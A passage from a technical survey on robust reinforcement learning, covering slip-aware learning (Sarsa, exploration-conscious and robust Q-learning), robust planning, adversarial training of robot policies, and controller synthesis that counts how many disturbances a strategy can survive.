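An agent can use experience to learn Q-values that account for later slips. The usual example is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal with a cliff between them. Every step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent explores by taking a random action 10% of the time (ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1).

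Two standard algorithms learn different routes here. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning therefore estimates the return the agent would get if it never took another random action, while Sarsa's estimate includes the effects of future random actions. In the textbook's comparison, which Drake University's *RL q learning* reproduces, Q-learning found the shortest path along the edge and occasionally fell off. Sarsa found a longer path through the upper part of the grid and earned more reward during training.

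If an agent acts at random 10% of the time and can move in four directions, its chance of falling is roughly 2.5% in each cell along the edge. Over ten such cells, its chance of falling at least once is about 22%. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the expected penalty is more than 22, while a detour adds only a few steps.

The random actions in this task are deliberate, and the designer can turn them off. If ε gradually falls to zero, the detour loses its advantage, just as vanishing trembles leave the short route as the only equilibrium in the two-route example. Sarsa prepares an agent for mistakes only if exploration during training resembles the slips that occur in use. Sarsa can also be erratic. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) found that it learned different paths at different learning rates, while Expected Sarsa, which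 averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one that occurred, was steadier.

### Exploration-conscious learning

Shani and colleagues turn this side effect of Sarsa into an explicit objective. They fix a probability α and a rule π₀, such as choosing uniformly at random. They then look for the policy with the highest return when π₀ chooses the action instead with probability α. As in trembling-hand planning, this is equivalent to solving an altered Markov decision process with the slips built into its rewards and transitions.

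An agent can learn the answer from experience in two ways, depending on which action's value it updates. Suppose the agent intends to go right but slips and goes down. The "expected" approach updates the value of going down and averages over possible slips when it evaluates the next state. This requires α and π₀, and the agent must observe which action was executed. The "surrogate" approach updates the value of intending to go right, treating the slip as part of the environment.

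The simplest form of the surrogate approach is ordinary Q-learning, except that the agent stores the action it intended instead of the one it executed. The update doesn't use the slip rate or the distribution of slips. If the agent slips in training the same way it will in use, it can prepare for its errors without a model of them, because the training data already include them. Shani and colleagues could not prove that this form converges, since an agent that keeps intending the same action may never learn about the others. They did prove convergence for a longer version that uses α and π₀.

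For this kind of slip, Shani and colleagues proved that the policy that is best at rate α does at least as well if the agent slips less often, though another policy may then be better. An agent that takes the long route because it expects to tremble 10% of the time still gets 12 if it never trembles, but it could have got 16.

The guarantee can fail for Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to a continuous action such as a motor's force. If two small targets sit one metre either side of centre, a thrower whose errors have a standard deviation of more than a metre does best to aim midway between them. If the thrower then stops making errors, the same aim misses both targets. As with the buttons, the error depends on the intended action.

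Shani and colleagues also bound how far a slipping agent can fall short of an infallible one. Let L be the most that the agent can lose, in any state, by letting π₀ act once and then acting optimally. If the estimated values are wrong by at most δ, the shortfall is at most

αL / (1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ / (1 − γ).

The first term is the loss from slips, which equals 1 when α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and L = 1. The second term is the loss from bad estimates. It shrinks as α grows, because an agent that slips more often acts on its misjudgements less often. L is large beside a cliff and small on open ground, so knowing where slips are dangerous is as useful as knowing how common they are.

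One experiment shows how this can make an agent too timid. In a modified cliff-walking maze, the agent could collect tiny rewards on the near side or go through a narrow passage to a goal worth 1. Finding the passage takes a lot of exploration, so the experiment used α = 0.3. At that rate, the best policy is to stay on the near side. This is right for an agent that really slips on 30% of its steps, but an agent that is only exploring gives up the main reward. Lowering α to 0.1 in and around the passage improved the results of the exploration-conscious agents but did not help ordinary Q-learning.

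They then applied the method to five Atari video games and six simulated robots. The Atari agents took a random action on 1% of steps in training and 0.1% in testing. The robots had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in training and none in testing. The scores below are for standard algorithms and the surrogate approach.

| Task | Training: standard | Training: surrogate | Test: standard | Test: surrogate |
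|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid (Atari) | 8,602 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 12,846 |
| Frostbite (Atari) | 1,191 | 1,908 | 1,720 | 2,686 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 350 | 357 | 402 | 392 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,255 | 3,848 | 2,729 | 4,579 |
| Hopper (robot) | 1,864 | 2,566 | 3,099 | 3,037 |

The training scores are better evidence of how the agents handle slips, because the agents earned them with the noise on. More surprisingly, the approach also did better in most of the tests, which had little or no noise. This is probably because an agent that avoids fatal mistakes lasts longer and sees more of the game. Shani and colleagues found that their agents learned sooner which regions to avoid. They chose the Atari games because they resemble cliff walking, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

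### Preparing for slips that never happen in training

Letting a robot fall off a cliff in order to teach it about falling is often too expensive. The method of Klima and colleagues puts the slips into the update instead. They assume that with a known probability κ something else takes control in the next state and picks the worst action. The learning target becomes

r + γ [(1 − κ) × max Q(s′, a′) + κ × min Q(s′, a′)].

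With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. The agent never has to experience a loss of control, but it must try the bad actions to learn how bad the worst one is.

In the two-route example, the worst action at each exposed step is to go over the edge. The rule therefore values the short route at 36(1 − κ)⁴ − 20, which is exactly the expected return of an agent that trembles at rate κ. Because the agent is given the correct κ, 5%, it values the short route at 9.32 and learns the right policy, which is to take the long route, without ever having slipped.

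The minimum is one case of a more general form, in which any set of policies can take control with given probabilities, which may depend on the state. A uniformly random policy represents a random fault, and other policies can represent attackers with their own goals. Klima and colleagues proved that the learned values converge to those of the altered problem if κ is fixed, and to the ordinary optimal values if κ shrinks to zero. They also proved the first result for two cooperating agents, at most one of which loses control at a time.

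In the experiments, agents trained for 100,000 episodes without any attacks and were then tested with attack probabilities between 0.1% and 20% per state, with κ set to the true value. On the cliff-walking task, the new methods were about level with Sarsa and Expected Sarsa. These already allow for random actions, and the grid has few safe routes. The second task, Puddle World, has many more. In it, two agents steer one robot around puddles, with one controlling vertical movement and the other horizontal. Here the robust version of Q-learning beat all the standard algorithms at every attack rate. Even at 0.1%, it found a path as short as the one from ordinary Q-learning but farther from the puddles.

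Klima and colleagues also tested the methods with the wrong κ. They kept it at 10% and varied the true attack rate around that value. The robust methods still did better than the others in Puddle World and about as well as Sarsa on the cliff.

The two-route example suggests why a rough estimate of the slip rate may be good enough. The best route changes only at a slip rate of about 2.9%, so an agent that assumes 10% makes the right choice whether the true rate is 5% or 20%. If the true rate is 1%, that agent loses 2.58 by being too careful, whereas an agent that assumes 1% when the true rate is 10% loses 8.38. In a problem like this one, where a fall is much worse than a detour, it is safer to overestimate the slip rate than to underestimate it.

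### What search at run time can repair

Stored values can be wrong because the environment has changed since training or the agent is in a state it rarely visited. Run-time search can correct some of these errors. The agent uses a model of the world to simulate what might follow from its current state, then chooses the action with the best results.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* presents a more cautious version of Monte-Carlo tree search. The standard method grows a tree of simulated futures and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches. The robust version estimates transition probabilities from those simulations and uses the worst distribution within a set distance of the estimate when it passes values back up the tree. The paper proves that the error in the estimated value of the current state shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations,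 the same order as for ordinary tree search.

One experiment uses Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, where each move has a given probability of slipping. The search plans with one slip probability, and the agent then acts under another. The experiment compares the success rates of ordinary search and a robust version that measures distance with the Wasserstein metric, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far.

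| Method and assumed slip rate | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 30% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, 30% | 58% | 32% | 20% |
| Ordinary, 50% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Robust, 50% | 28% | 18% | 10% |

The robust search did better everywhere, but protection against a wrong slip rate can't be the whole reason, because it also did better when the assumed rate was correct (32% to 10% at a rate of 30%). At a true rate of 50%, ordinary search succeeded more often when it assumed 30% than when it assumed the correct 50%. Neither result should have happened if ordinary search had found the best plan for the correct rate, so the searches must have stopped well short of the best plan. Part of the robust version's advantage therefore probably comes from making better use of a limited number of simulations. Planning for a very high slip rate also hurt both methods,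 perhaps because so few simulated attempts reached the goal.

Search can also fail when the neural network guiding it gives wrong value estimates. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses a network to suggest actions and estimate values during the search. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained such agents in 8-by-8 mazes and then moved the gaps in the walls. The search had a correct model of the new maze, but the network still gave high values to the places where the gaps had been. Bumping into a wall carried no penalty, so the simulated agent kept trying to walk through it, and the false values declined only slowly.

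Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. It always follows the branch with the highest current estimate, keeps the useful part of the tree after each real step, and deletes any action that leads back to a state already visited on the same simulated path. With these changes, the agent acted almost optimally in all the altered mazes, even with a small planning budget. Standard AlphaZero did badly when the positions of the gaps were reversed, and more planning hardly helped. Without deleting the actions that lead back to visited states, the new method's return also dropped close to zero on those mazes.

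These mazes have no slips, and the rule that made the most difference may not work when actions can slip. In the slippery corridor, a failed step leaves the agent where it was, so a search that deletes every action that returns to an earlier state could delete the correct action after one unlucky simulation. Tamassia and Böhmer list random environments as future work.

A third approach leaves the trained policy in control and steps in only when something seems to be going wrong. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, do this for robot arms without access to the policy's inner workings. They record the policy's behavior and label each attempt as a success or a failure. From these recordings they train an estimate of how close the policy is to completing its task and a model that predicts the results of the robot's movements. If the estimate shows a loss of progress, a planner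 searches for a short series of corrective movements to bring the robot to a state from which the original policy can finish the task, then hands control back.

Crosby and colleagues tested this on ten simulated kitchen tasks with π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It normally succeeds 98% of the time, but when they shifted the starting positions of the arm and the objects, its success rate fell to 72.6%. The planner raised it to 81.5%. Of 3,000 pairs of trials with identical starting conditions, 369 succeeded only with the planner and 102 only without it.

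This balance depended heavily on the quality of the progress estimate. In a comparison on four of the tasks, the planner rescued 211 failures and broke 38 successes. With a different kind of estimate, it rescued 152 and broke 120, so it gave little net benefit. Errors in the predictive model also caused failures. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the model sometimes predicted a successful grasp where there was none, and the robot knocked the bottle over.

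On a real robot opening a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials). The planner didn't intervene in 16 of these 50 trials, and all 16 succeeded. It intervened in the other 34, and 20 of them still failed. The system detected every attempt that was going to fail, but often couldn't find a way to prevent the failure.

All these disturbances changed the starting positions, and none altered the robot's actions during the task. An occasional slip might well leave the arm in a similar position, from which the planner could recover. Constant slipping would be harder to handle because the corrective movements would go wrong too. Crosby and colleagues also trained the system on the kind of disturbance it would face, using 200 attempts per simulated task with starting positions shifted in the same way as in the tests. When they made the shifts 50% larger in a further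 test, the planner still helped in seven of eight conditions.

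## Is it enough to know how often an adversary can override an action?

An agent may know how often its chosen action will be replaced without knowing which action will replace it. It can then prepare for the worst by assuming that an adversary picks the replacement, as in the learning rule of Klima and colleagues. That rule looks up the worst action in a table, which is impossible for a robot whose motors can apply any force within a range. For such robots, researchers usually train a second policy to act as the adversary.

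### Training against an opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) popularized this kind of training in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned, as Tessler and colleagues later did about heavy robots, that an error in a simulator has much the same effect as an unexpected force. A policy that withstands a wide range of unexpected forces should therefore also cope with many changes in mass and friction, without anyone listing those changes in advance.

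The method trains one policy for the robot and one for the adversary. Both observe the state and act at every step, and the adversary loses whatever reward the robot gains. The policies take turns training, starting with the robot's, while the other is held fixed. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to resist only that adversary's behavior.

Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the same controls as the robot, but instead let it push with limited force on selected points, such as a walking robot's feet. The adversary learned some subtle attacks. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have done less harm because the cart could have slowed down.

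The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and tested them without disturbances. On four tasks, policies trained with an adversary had a higher average return. The best single policies differed less. With adversarial training, the top return rose from 5,093 to 5,444 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and from 5,418 to 5,854 on the two-legged Walker2d, but it fell slightly on the other two tasks. The adversarially trained policies also did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

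The adversary's strength is hard to set. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can make any task impossible. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues show the effect on a walking robot, which spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving, where it could learn little about walking. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training had trouble converging even on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory.

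Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, compared several robust methods on six simulated robots. One was domain randomisation, which varies physical parameters such as mass at random during training and maximises the average return rather than the worst-case return. It still often had a better worst-case return than the method of Pinto and colleagues. In most environments, Pinto and colleagues' method also had a lower average return than TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection against perturbations.

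Wu and colleagues make training steadier by restraining the adversary when the robot is in a risky state. They give each state a risk score that rises when, for example, the torso drops below a set height, and subtract this score from the adversary's reward. On the walking task, this gave higher and less variable returns than training with an adversary that ignored risk, while attacking harder in risky states destabilised training. The designer has to specify which states are risky, so the method needs more knowledge of the task, though not of the perturbation.

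### Two ways to interfere with an action

Tessler and colleagues give the adversary the agent's controls and limit its influence with a single number α between 0 and 1. They define two versions of the problem.

In the probabilistic version, the agent's action a takes effect with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b with probability α. With α = 0.1, the adversary fully controls about one step in ten. Tessler and colleagues compare this to someone suddenly pushing a robot.

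In the noisy version, the adversary interferes at every step but has only partial control. The executed action is

(1 − α)a + αb.

Suppose a motor's force can range from −1 to 1 and the agent chooses 0.5. With α = 0.1, the adversary can change this to any force between 0.35 and 0.55. The effect is similar to that of a constant force, or of a robot being heavier or lighter than expected. The name is slightly misleading, since the adversary picks the disturbance deliberately.

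In the probabilistic version, the agent never needs to randomise. At each step, either the agent's action or the adversary's takes effect, so the agent's best choice does not depend on the adversary's. The agent can take the action with the highest Q-value, as long as the Q-values account for later interference. The best worst-case value of a state is then (1 − α) times its highest Q-value plus α times its lowest, as in the rule of Klima and colleagues.

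In the noisy version, the executed action combines the agent's action with the adversary's, and the agent can do better by choosing at random. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state example in which the reward is the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, the executed action is 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. Always choosing −1 gives the same reward. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose between 1 and −1, the expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², where b is the adversary's action. The adversary can then do no better than choose b = 0, which gives the agent 0.81. This assumes that the adversary knows the agent's policy but cannot see the result of the coin toss.

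### Solving the game by policy iteration

For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues alternate between the two players:

1. Keep the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best policy against it. This is an ordinary decision problem, the same one that Shani and colleagues solve for an agent whose slips follow a known rule.
2. Calculate the value of each state under the two current policies. Then find the action in each state that would do the most harm if the adversary took it there once.
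3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards those harmful actions, and go back to step 1.

Suppose α is 5% in the two-route example, and the adversary starts by harmlessly stepping away from the drop. The agent takes the short route and gets 16. The most harmful action on each exposed step is to go over the edge. If η is 0.5, the updated adversary does this half the time it has control, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% per step. The short route is still worth 12.53, and the agent stays on it. After another update, the adversary goes over the edge three-quarters of the time it has control. The short route is now worth 10.90, and the agent switches to the long one. With η = 1, it would have switched after the first update.

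Tessler and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error in the state values by at most 1 − η + γη. If γ is 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for full updates (η = 1) and 0.95 for half-sized ones (η = 0.5). The error therefore falls to a hundredth of its original size within 44 rounds with full updates and within 90 with half-sized ones. They expect smaller updates to be less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated values, but they have not proved this.

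The noisy version also converges, but each round takes more computation. The harm from an adversary's action now depends on what the agent does at the same moment, so the algorithm can't find the most harmful action by simple minimisation. It has to solve a small game in every state, and the players may need to randomise their actions.

### Which errors does α cover?

The designer supplies only α, but that number implies an uncertainty set. In the probabilistic version, the set contains every environment whose transition probabilities have the form

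(1 − α) × P(s′ | s, a) + α × Σ over b of π̄(b | s) × P(s′ | s, b),

where π̄ can be any policy of the adversary. The rewards are mixed in the same way.

The guarantee also covers errors that are not deliberate attacks. If the intended action has at least a 1 − α chance of taking effect at every step, whatever has happened before, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value. The errors can be random, have a probability below α, or depend on the action the agent attempts.

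The policy with the best guarantee may be the wrong one for the errors that actually occur. In the three-button example, an agent that prepares for an adversary with α = 10% aims for the middle button, although the left one is the better target for a finger that sometimes lands too far to the right.

Some errors fall outside the set, such as the failed steps in the slippery corridor, which no available action reproduces. Errors that come in runs also fall outside it. Suppose a robot can recover from one slip but falls if it slips on two particular steps in a row. If slips are independent and happen on 5% of steps, the chance of slipping on both is 0.25%. If slips always come in pairs, at the same overall rate, the chance is about 2.5%. Once the first slip of a pair has happened, the second is certain, so its probability is far above α.

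With α = 0.1, the two versions cover different faults. A worn motor that always delivers 80% of the intended force makes an error on almost every step, so the probabilistic version does not cover it. The noisy version does, because the adversary can choose b = −a, which gives 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a. If the motor instead works perfectly but cuts out on one step in twenty, the probabilistic version covers the fault, assuming that zero force is an available action. The noisy version does not, because its adversary can never reduce a full-strength action to zero.

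Other lasting changes, such as a slippery floor, may not correspond to any change in the action. *Taming the Adversary* points out that, in general, an adversary confined to the action has limited influence and suits uncertainty about actions better than persistent disturbances to the dynamics. Tessler and colleagues regard needing only α as a major advantage, but they acknowledge that it also prevents the method from handling every kind of perturbation. They mention that α could vary from state to state. This would help if slips were more likely in some places, but someone would have to know which ones.

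### Tests on simulated robots

For robots, Tessler and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with neural networks. They adapted DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained one network to choose the agent's actions, another to choose the adversary's, and a third to estimate the combined policy's value. The convergence proof does not apply to these networks. Both policies are deterministic, so the noisy version cannot find solutions like the coin toss.

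They first compared settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, trying α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, 2 to 20 agent updates per adversary update, and three exploration methods. They trained each combination with five random seeds, then tested the final policies over 100 episodes without an adversary but with body masses not used in training.

The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but its results had no clear relation to α, and slight changes in the settings could change them radically. Even without exploration noise of its own, the probabilistic version beat ordinary DDPG. The adversary's interference seems to have provided enough variety for the agent to explore.

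Tessler and colleagues then set α to 0.1 for both versions and tried them on other simulated robots, changing the robots' masses and replacing some of the actions with random ones. On most robots, both versions did better than DDPG, even when nothing was perturbed. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, which keeps a policy from fitting its training conditions too closely.

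In these experiments, α came from trials rather than from a known slip rate. The trials used Hopper with altered masses, which is one of the perturbations the method was meant to withstand. The same value then worked on most of the other robots, so it may not need tuning for each one. But a designer who cannot try out realistic perturbations would have to guess α.

The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. This may be because the settings had been tuned for Hopper, or because an adversary with this much control makes balancing too hard.

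Two further experiments tested where the benefits come from. In the first, the agent collected its data without interference, and the adversary appeared only in the learning updates. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version needed the adversary during data collection as well. That is a drawback for training a real robot, because the adversary could make it do harmful things.

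The second experiment gave the adversary more updates than the agent. Performance dropped, although in theory the probabilistic version should reach the same result whichever player adapts to the other. The drop may be entirely because the agent received fewer updates than before, but the stronger adversary may also have pushed the agent towards a poor solution too early.

### How much experience does it take?

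Tessler and colleagues prove convergence but do not establish how many episodes an agent needs if it has to learn the environment from experience. Liu and colleagues do so for the probabilistic version in tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. They write ρ for the probability that Tessler and colleagues call α.

The main algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the worst-case value of each action. With probability 1 − ρ, it takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Otherwise, it simulates the adversary by taking the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. After each episode, it updates its model of the environment and recalculates both estimates. The gap between them at the starting state is a certificate that bounds, with high probability, how far the current policy's worst-case return falls below the best possible one.

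To get within Δ of the best worst-case return, for small Δ, the algorithm needs a number of episodes on the order of

S × A × H³ / Δ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs at least this order of experience even when actions never go wrong. So an agent that knows the override rate can prepare for the worst at almost no extra cost in data, at least in the order of growth. The reason is the simple structure of the problem, in which the two actions never combine. General algorithms for two-player zero-sum games have bounds that are larger by a factor of A or H².

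Liu and colleagues also give a model-free version, whose bound grows with H⁵ instead of H³. For episodes of 100 steps, the bound is 10,000 times larger, although the real difference could be much smaller.

The main algorithm was trained with ρ = 0.2 on cliff walking and on the inverted pendulum. In tests, the agent's actions were replaced at various rates, either with random actions or with a fixed bad one (a step down towards the cliff in cliff walking, a leftward push of 0.5 newtons in the pendulum task). Overall, the algorithm earned much more reward than a similar one without protection against errors, and it converged faster than the method of Klima and colleagues.

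Tessler and colleagues' deep-learning version failed on the same pendulum task with an α of only 0.1. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that balancing is possible despite frequent overrides, and that the earlier failure may have had more to do with the training. A practical drawback of Liu and colleagues' algorithm is that it takes the action it estimates to be worst on a fifth of its training steps, which is fine in a simulator but not on an expensive robot. Klima and colleagues' agents trained without such attacks.

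### Calculating the worst disturbance

Training a second policy takes extra experience and, as Wu and colleagues found, can go badly wrong. Nie and colleagues avoid training one with Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration, which needs the bound ε on the size of each disturbance δ instead of the rate at which an adversary can override actions.

The method estimates how well a policy would do against the best possible adversary by repeatedly applying the update

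Q_adv(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × E over s′ of [ min over δ of E over a′ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ],

where a′ is the policy's next action. The minimum stands in for the adversary, so there is no second policy to train. Each update shrinks the largest error in the estimates by at least the factor γ. The method then changes the policy to maximise these worst-case values and starts again. Nie and colleagues proved that no such change lowers the policy's worst-case value in any state, and that the process converges to the best policy.

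These proofs assume exact calculations. In practice, a neural network estimates Q_adv, and the algorithm searches for the most harmful δ with 15 to 20 gradient steps. A second network estimates ordinary returns, and the policy learns from a weighted combination of the two estimates. In the version based on TD3, a policy change that improves one estimate sometimes worsens the other. The algorithm then removes the conflicting part of each estimate's update before it changes the policy. Without this correction, the average undisturbed return on Hopper fell from 3,618 to 3,073.

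Nie and colleagues compared their method with TD3 and with both versions of Tessler and colleagues' method, reporting whichever version scored higher. They used at least ten random seeds and several kinds of attack. The table gives the average returns without an attack and under the strongest attack, which uses a separately trained estimate of Q_adv to find each policy's weak points.

| Robot | Attack | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
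|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | none | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 |
| Ant | strongest | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | none | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Walker2d | strongest | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | none | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper | strongest | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | none | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
| HalfCheetah | strongest | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

The low scores in the fourth column conflict with the 2019 experiments, in which training against an adversary usually raised undisturbed performance. The baseline in those experiments was DDPG, while the baseline here is TD3, a later improvement on DDPG. The settings may also matter, because the older method comes closest to TD3 on Hopper, the robot for which Tessler and colleagues tuned it, and does worst on Ant and HalfCheetah. It is unclear how much of the gap the method itself causes.

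The new method had the best average in every row, but it didn't fully protect the robots from the strongest attack, under which Hopper still lost about three-quarters of its return. A much simpler approach, adding random noise to the actions during ordinary TD3 training, sometimes came close. On Walker2d it scored 1,064 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,172 for the new method, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The gains were clearer when Nie and colleagues combined their method with PPO, another standard algorithm. On Hopper, this raised the return under the strongest attack from 1,473 to 2,575, and the undisturbed return from 3,180 to 3,413.

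Searching for the worst disturbance slows training. On Walker2d, training took 5.41 hours, compared with 1.87 hours for the same number of steps with TD3. But the new method learned more from each step and matched TD3's undisturbed return after 2.70 hours.

The designer also has to choose ε. Nie and colleagues set it between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the task, for actions that range from −1 to 1. On Walker2d, they trained policies with several values and tested them against disturbances of up to 0.2. Training values between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best overall. Smaller values did better against weak attacks and larger ones against strong attacks, so the best ε depends on how adversarial the disturbances are as well as how large.

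Nie and colleagues note that their work covers only continuous control, not choices among separate actions such as the buttons. They also note that it assumes the maximum strength of the disturbance, ε, stays the same throughout an episode, although it may vary in real use. If a gust of wind exceeds ε for even a few steps, the guarantee no longer applies. A designer can raise ε to cover the gust, but must then prepare the robot for disturbances of that size at every step.

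## Can one count the errors a plan survives instead of modelling them?

A designer worried about rare, strong gusts of wind can ignore them, prepare for one at every step, or ask how many a policy can survive. In *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (2016), Dallal, Neider and Tabuada looked for the strategy that survives the most disturbances. Their model is a game on a graph between a controller and its environment, in which each chooses the next move in some of the states. Extra "disturbance edges", which have no probabilities, show where the system can end up if one of the controller's moves goes wrong. The environment tries to make the controller fail, but it doesn't decide when a disturbance happens.

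Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann illustrate the idea in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* with a girl, Alice, whose father keeps asking her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, which is bearable as long as it doesn't go on forever. If she sends her younger brother, he may drop the jug, which is a disaster even if it happens only once. All three strategies work when nothing goes wrong, so an ordinary analysis can't rank them, but they can be ranked by how many disturbances each one survives.

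The breaking point of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that can make it miss its goal. In the two-route example, if the goal is to arrive without falling, the short route has a breaking point of 1 and the long route has no breaking point. A strategy is optimally resilient if its breaking point from every state is the highest that any strategy can achieve from that state.

### Working backwards from failure

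The algorithm of Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann starts from the states that are already lost:

1. Give the value 0 to every state from which the controller loses even without disturbances.
2. If a disturbance can lead from a state to one with value k, give the first state a value of at most k + 1.
3. If the environment can force the system into a state with value k, or the controller can avoid such states only by missing its goal, give the state a value of at most k.
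4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

They apply it to a game with ten states, each labelled with a number. The controller wins if the highest number that appears infinitely often is even. This rule, called a parity condition, can express goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

| State | Reason | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | the controller has already lost | 0 |
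| v2 | a disturbance leads to v1 | 1 |
| v3 | the environment can force a move to v2 | 1 |
| v4 | waiting here forever loses, so the controller must move to v2 | 1 |
| v6 | the environment can force a move to v4 | 1 |
| v5 | a disturbance leads to v3 | 2 |
| v7, v8 | only endless disturbances do harm | infinite |
| v9, v10 | even endless disturbances do no harm | none |

The last four states never receive a value. To tell them apart, the algorithm gives the environment full control over the disturbances and solves the resulting game. If the controller still wins from a state, it can withstand infinitely many disturbances from there.

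The calculation requires solving roughly as many ordinary games as there are states. Finding an optimally resilient strategy therefore adds only polynomial overhead to solving the ordinary game. For parity games, the total running time is quasipolynomial, which is slightly more than polynomial, and the best strategy needs no memory.

This result requires a finite graph and a way to solve both the ordinary game and every version of it in which some states are off limits. From every state in each of these games, one side must have a winning strategy. The winner must also not depend on any finite opening stretch of play. The goal of visiting a certain state no more than five times violates this last condition. No state is lost at the outset, so step 1 assigns no zeros and the algorithm stops. Making the number of past visits part of the state solves this problem, but makes the graph larger.

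Infinite graphs are much harder. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, studied programs that call themselves, whose stack of unfinished calls can grow without limit. Their algorithm for finding how many exceptions such a program can tolerate takes triply exponential time. If every state has only finitely many successors, an optimally resilient strategy for staying safe always exists. Without that restriction, there may be a strategy that survives any given number of disturbances, but no single strategy that survives every finite number.

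Strategies with the same breaking points can still differ in quality. In another example from Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, one strategy reaches an undesirable state only after two disturbances in a row. A second strategy can reach it after a single disturbance, but spends less time in states where disturbances are possible. Both survive any finite number of disturbances, so they rank equally by that count.

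### Where the disturbance edges come from

Someone has to draw the disturbance edges, but Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* that a good disturbance model is often hard to obtain. They derive the edges automatically for systems such as mobile robots. In their example, a robot fetches coffee and sometimes drives through spilled water, which makes its movements imprecise. No controller can guarantee that the robot fetches the coffee if the designer assumes that there may be water everywhere all the time. But if the designer assumes a dry floor, the robot may drive close to a door frame and hit it when the floor is wet.

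Samuel and colleagues require two sets of disturbances, a normal one and a larger one that includes rare spikes. They divide the robot's continuous space into a finite grid and calculate which cells each action can lead to under each set. Outcomes that appear only under the larger set become disturbance edges. The resulting controller is guaranteed to meet its goal under normal disturbances and tolerates as many spikes as possible, to within the accuracy of the grid. The designer no longer has to list individual faults but still needs equations for the robot's motion and a bound on the size of the spikes.

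### Breaking points in a random environment

The games so far involve no randomness. Grover and colleagues extend the count to environments where the outcomes of actions have known probabilities but the disturbances do not. The goal also includes a probability threshold, such as reaching a target with a probability above 40%. An adversary defeats a strategy by lowering its probability of success to the threshold or below.

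The number of disturbances can now vary from one run to the next, so there are two ways to count them. The worst-case breaking point is the smallest k for which an adversary can break the strategy using at most k disturbances in every run. The expected breaking point is the lowest average number of disturbances per run with which an adversary can break it.

In an example from Grover and colleagues with a threshold of 40%, the worst-case breaking point is 2 and the expected one is 1.1. The expected figure comes from an adversary that always disturbs the agent in the first state and disturbs it 20% of the time in the second. The following probabilities, chosen here for illustration, give the same results. Without a disturbance, the agent always reaches the target from the first state. If disturbed there, it fails half the time and otherwise moves to the second state. From the second state,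 it fails 10% of the time if left alone and 60% of the time if disturbed again.

To break the strategy, the adversary has to raise the probability of failure to at least 60%. A single disturbance raises it to only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. Disturbing the agent in both states raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. If the adversary disturbs the agent in the second state only 20% of the time, the agent fails there with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the total is exactly 60%. The average number of disturbances is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1.

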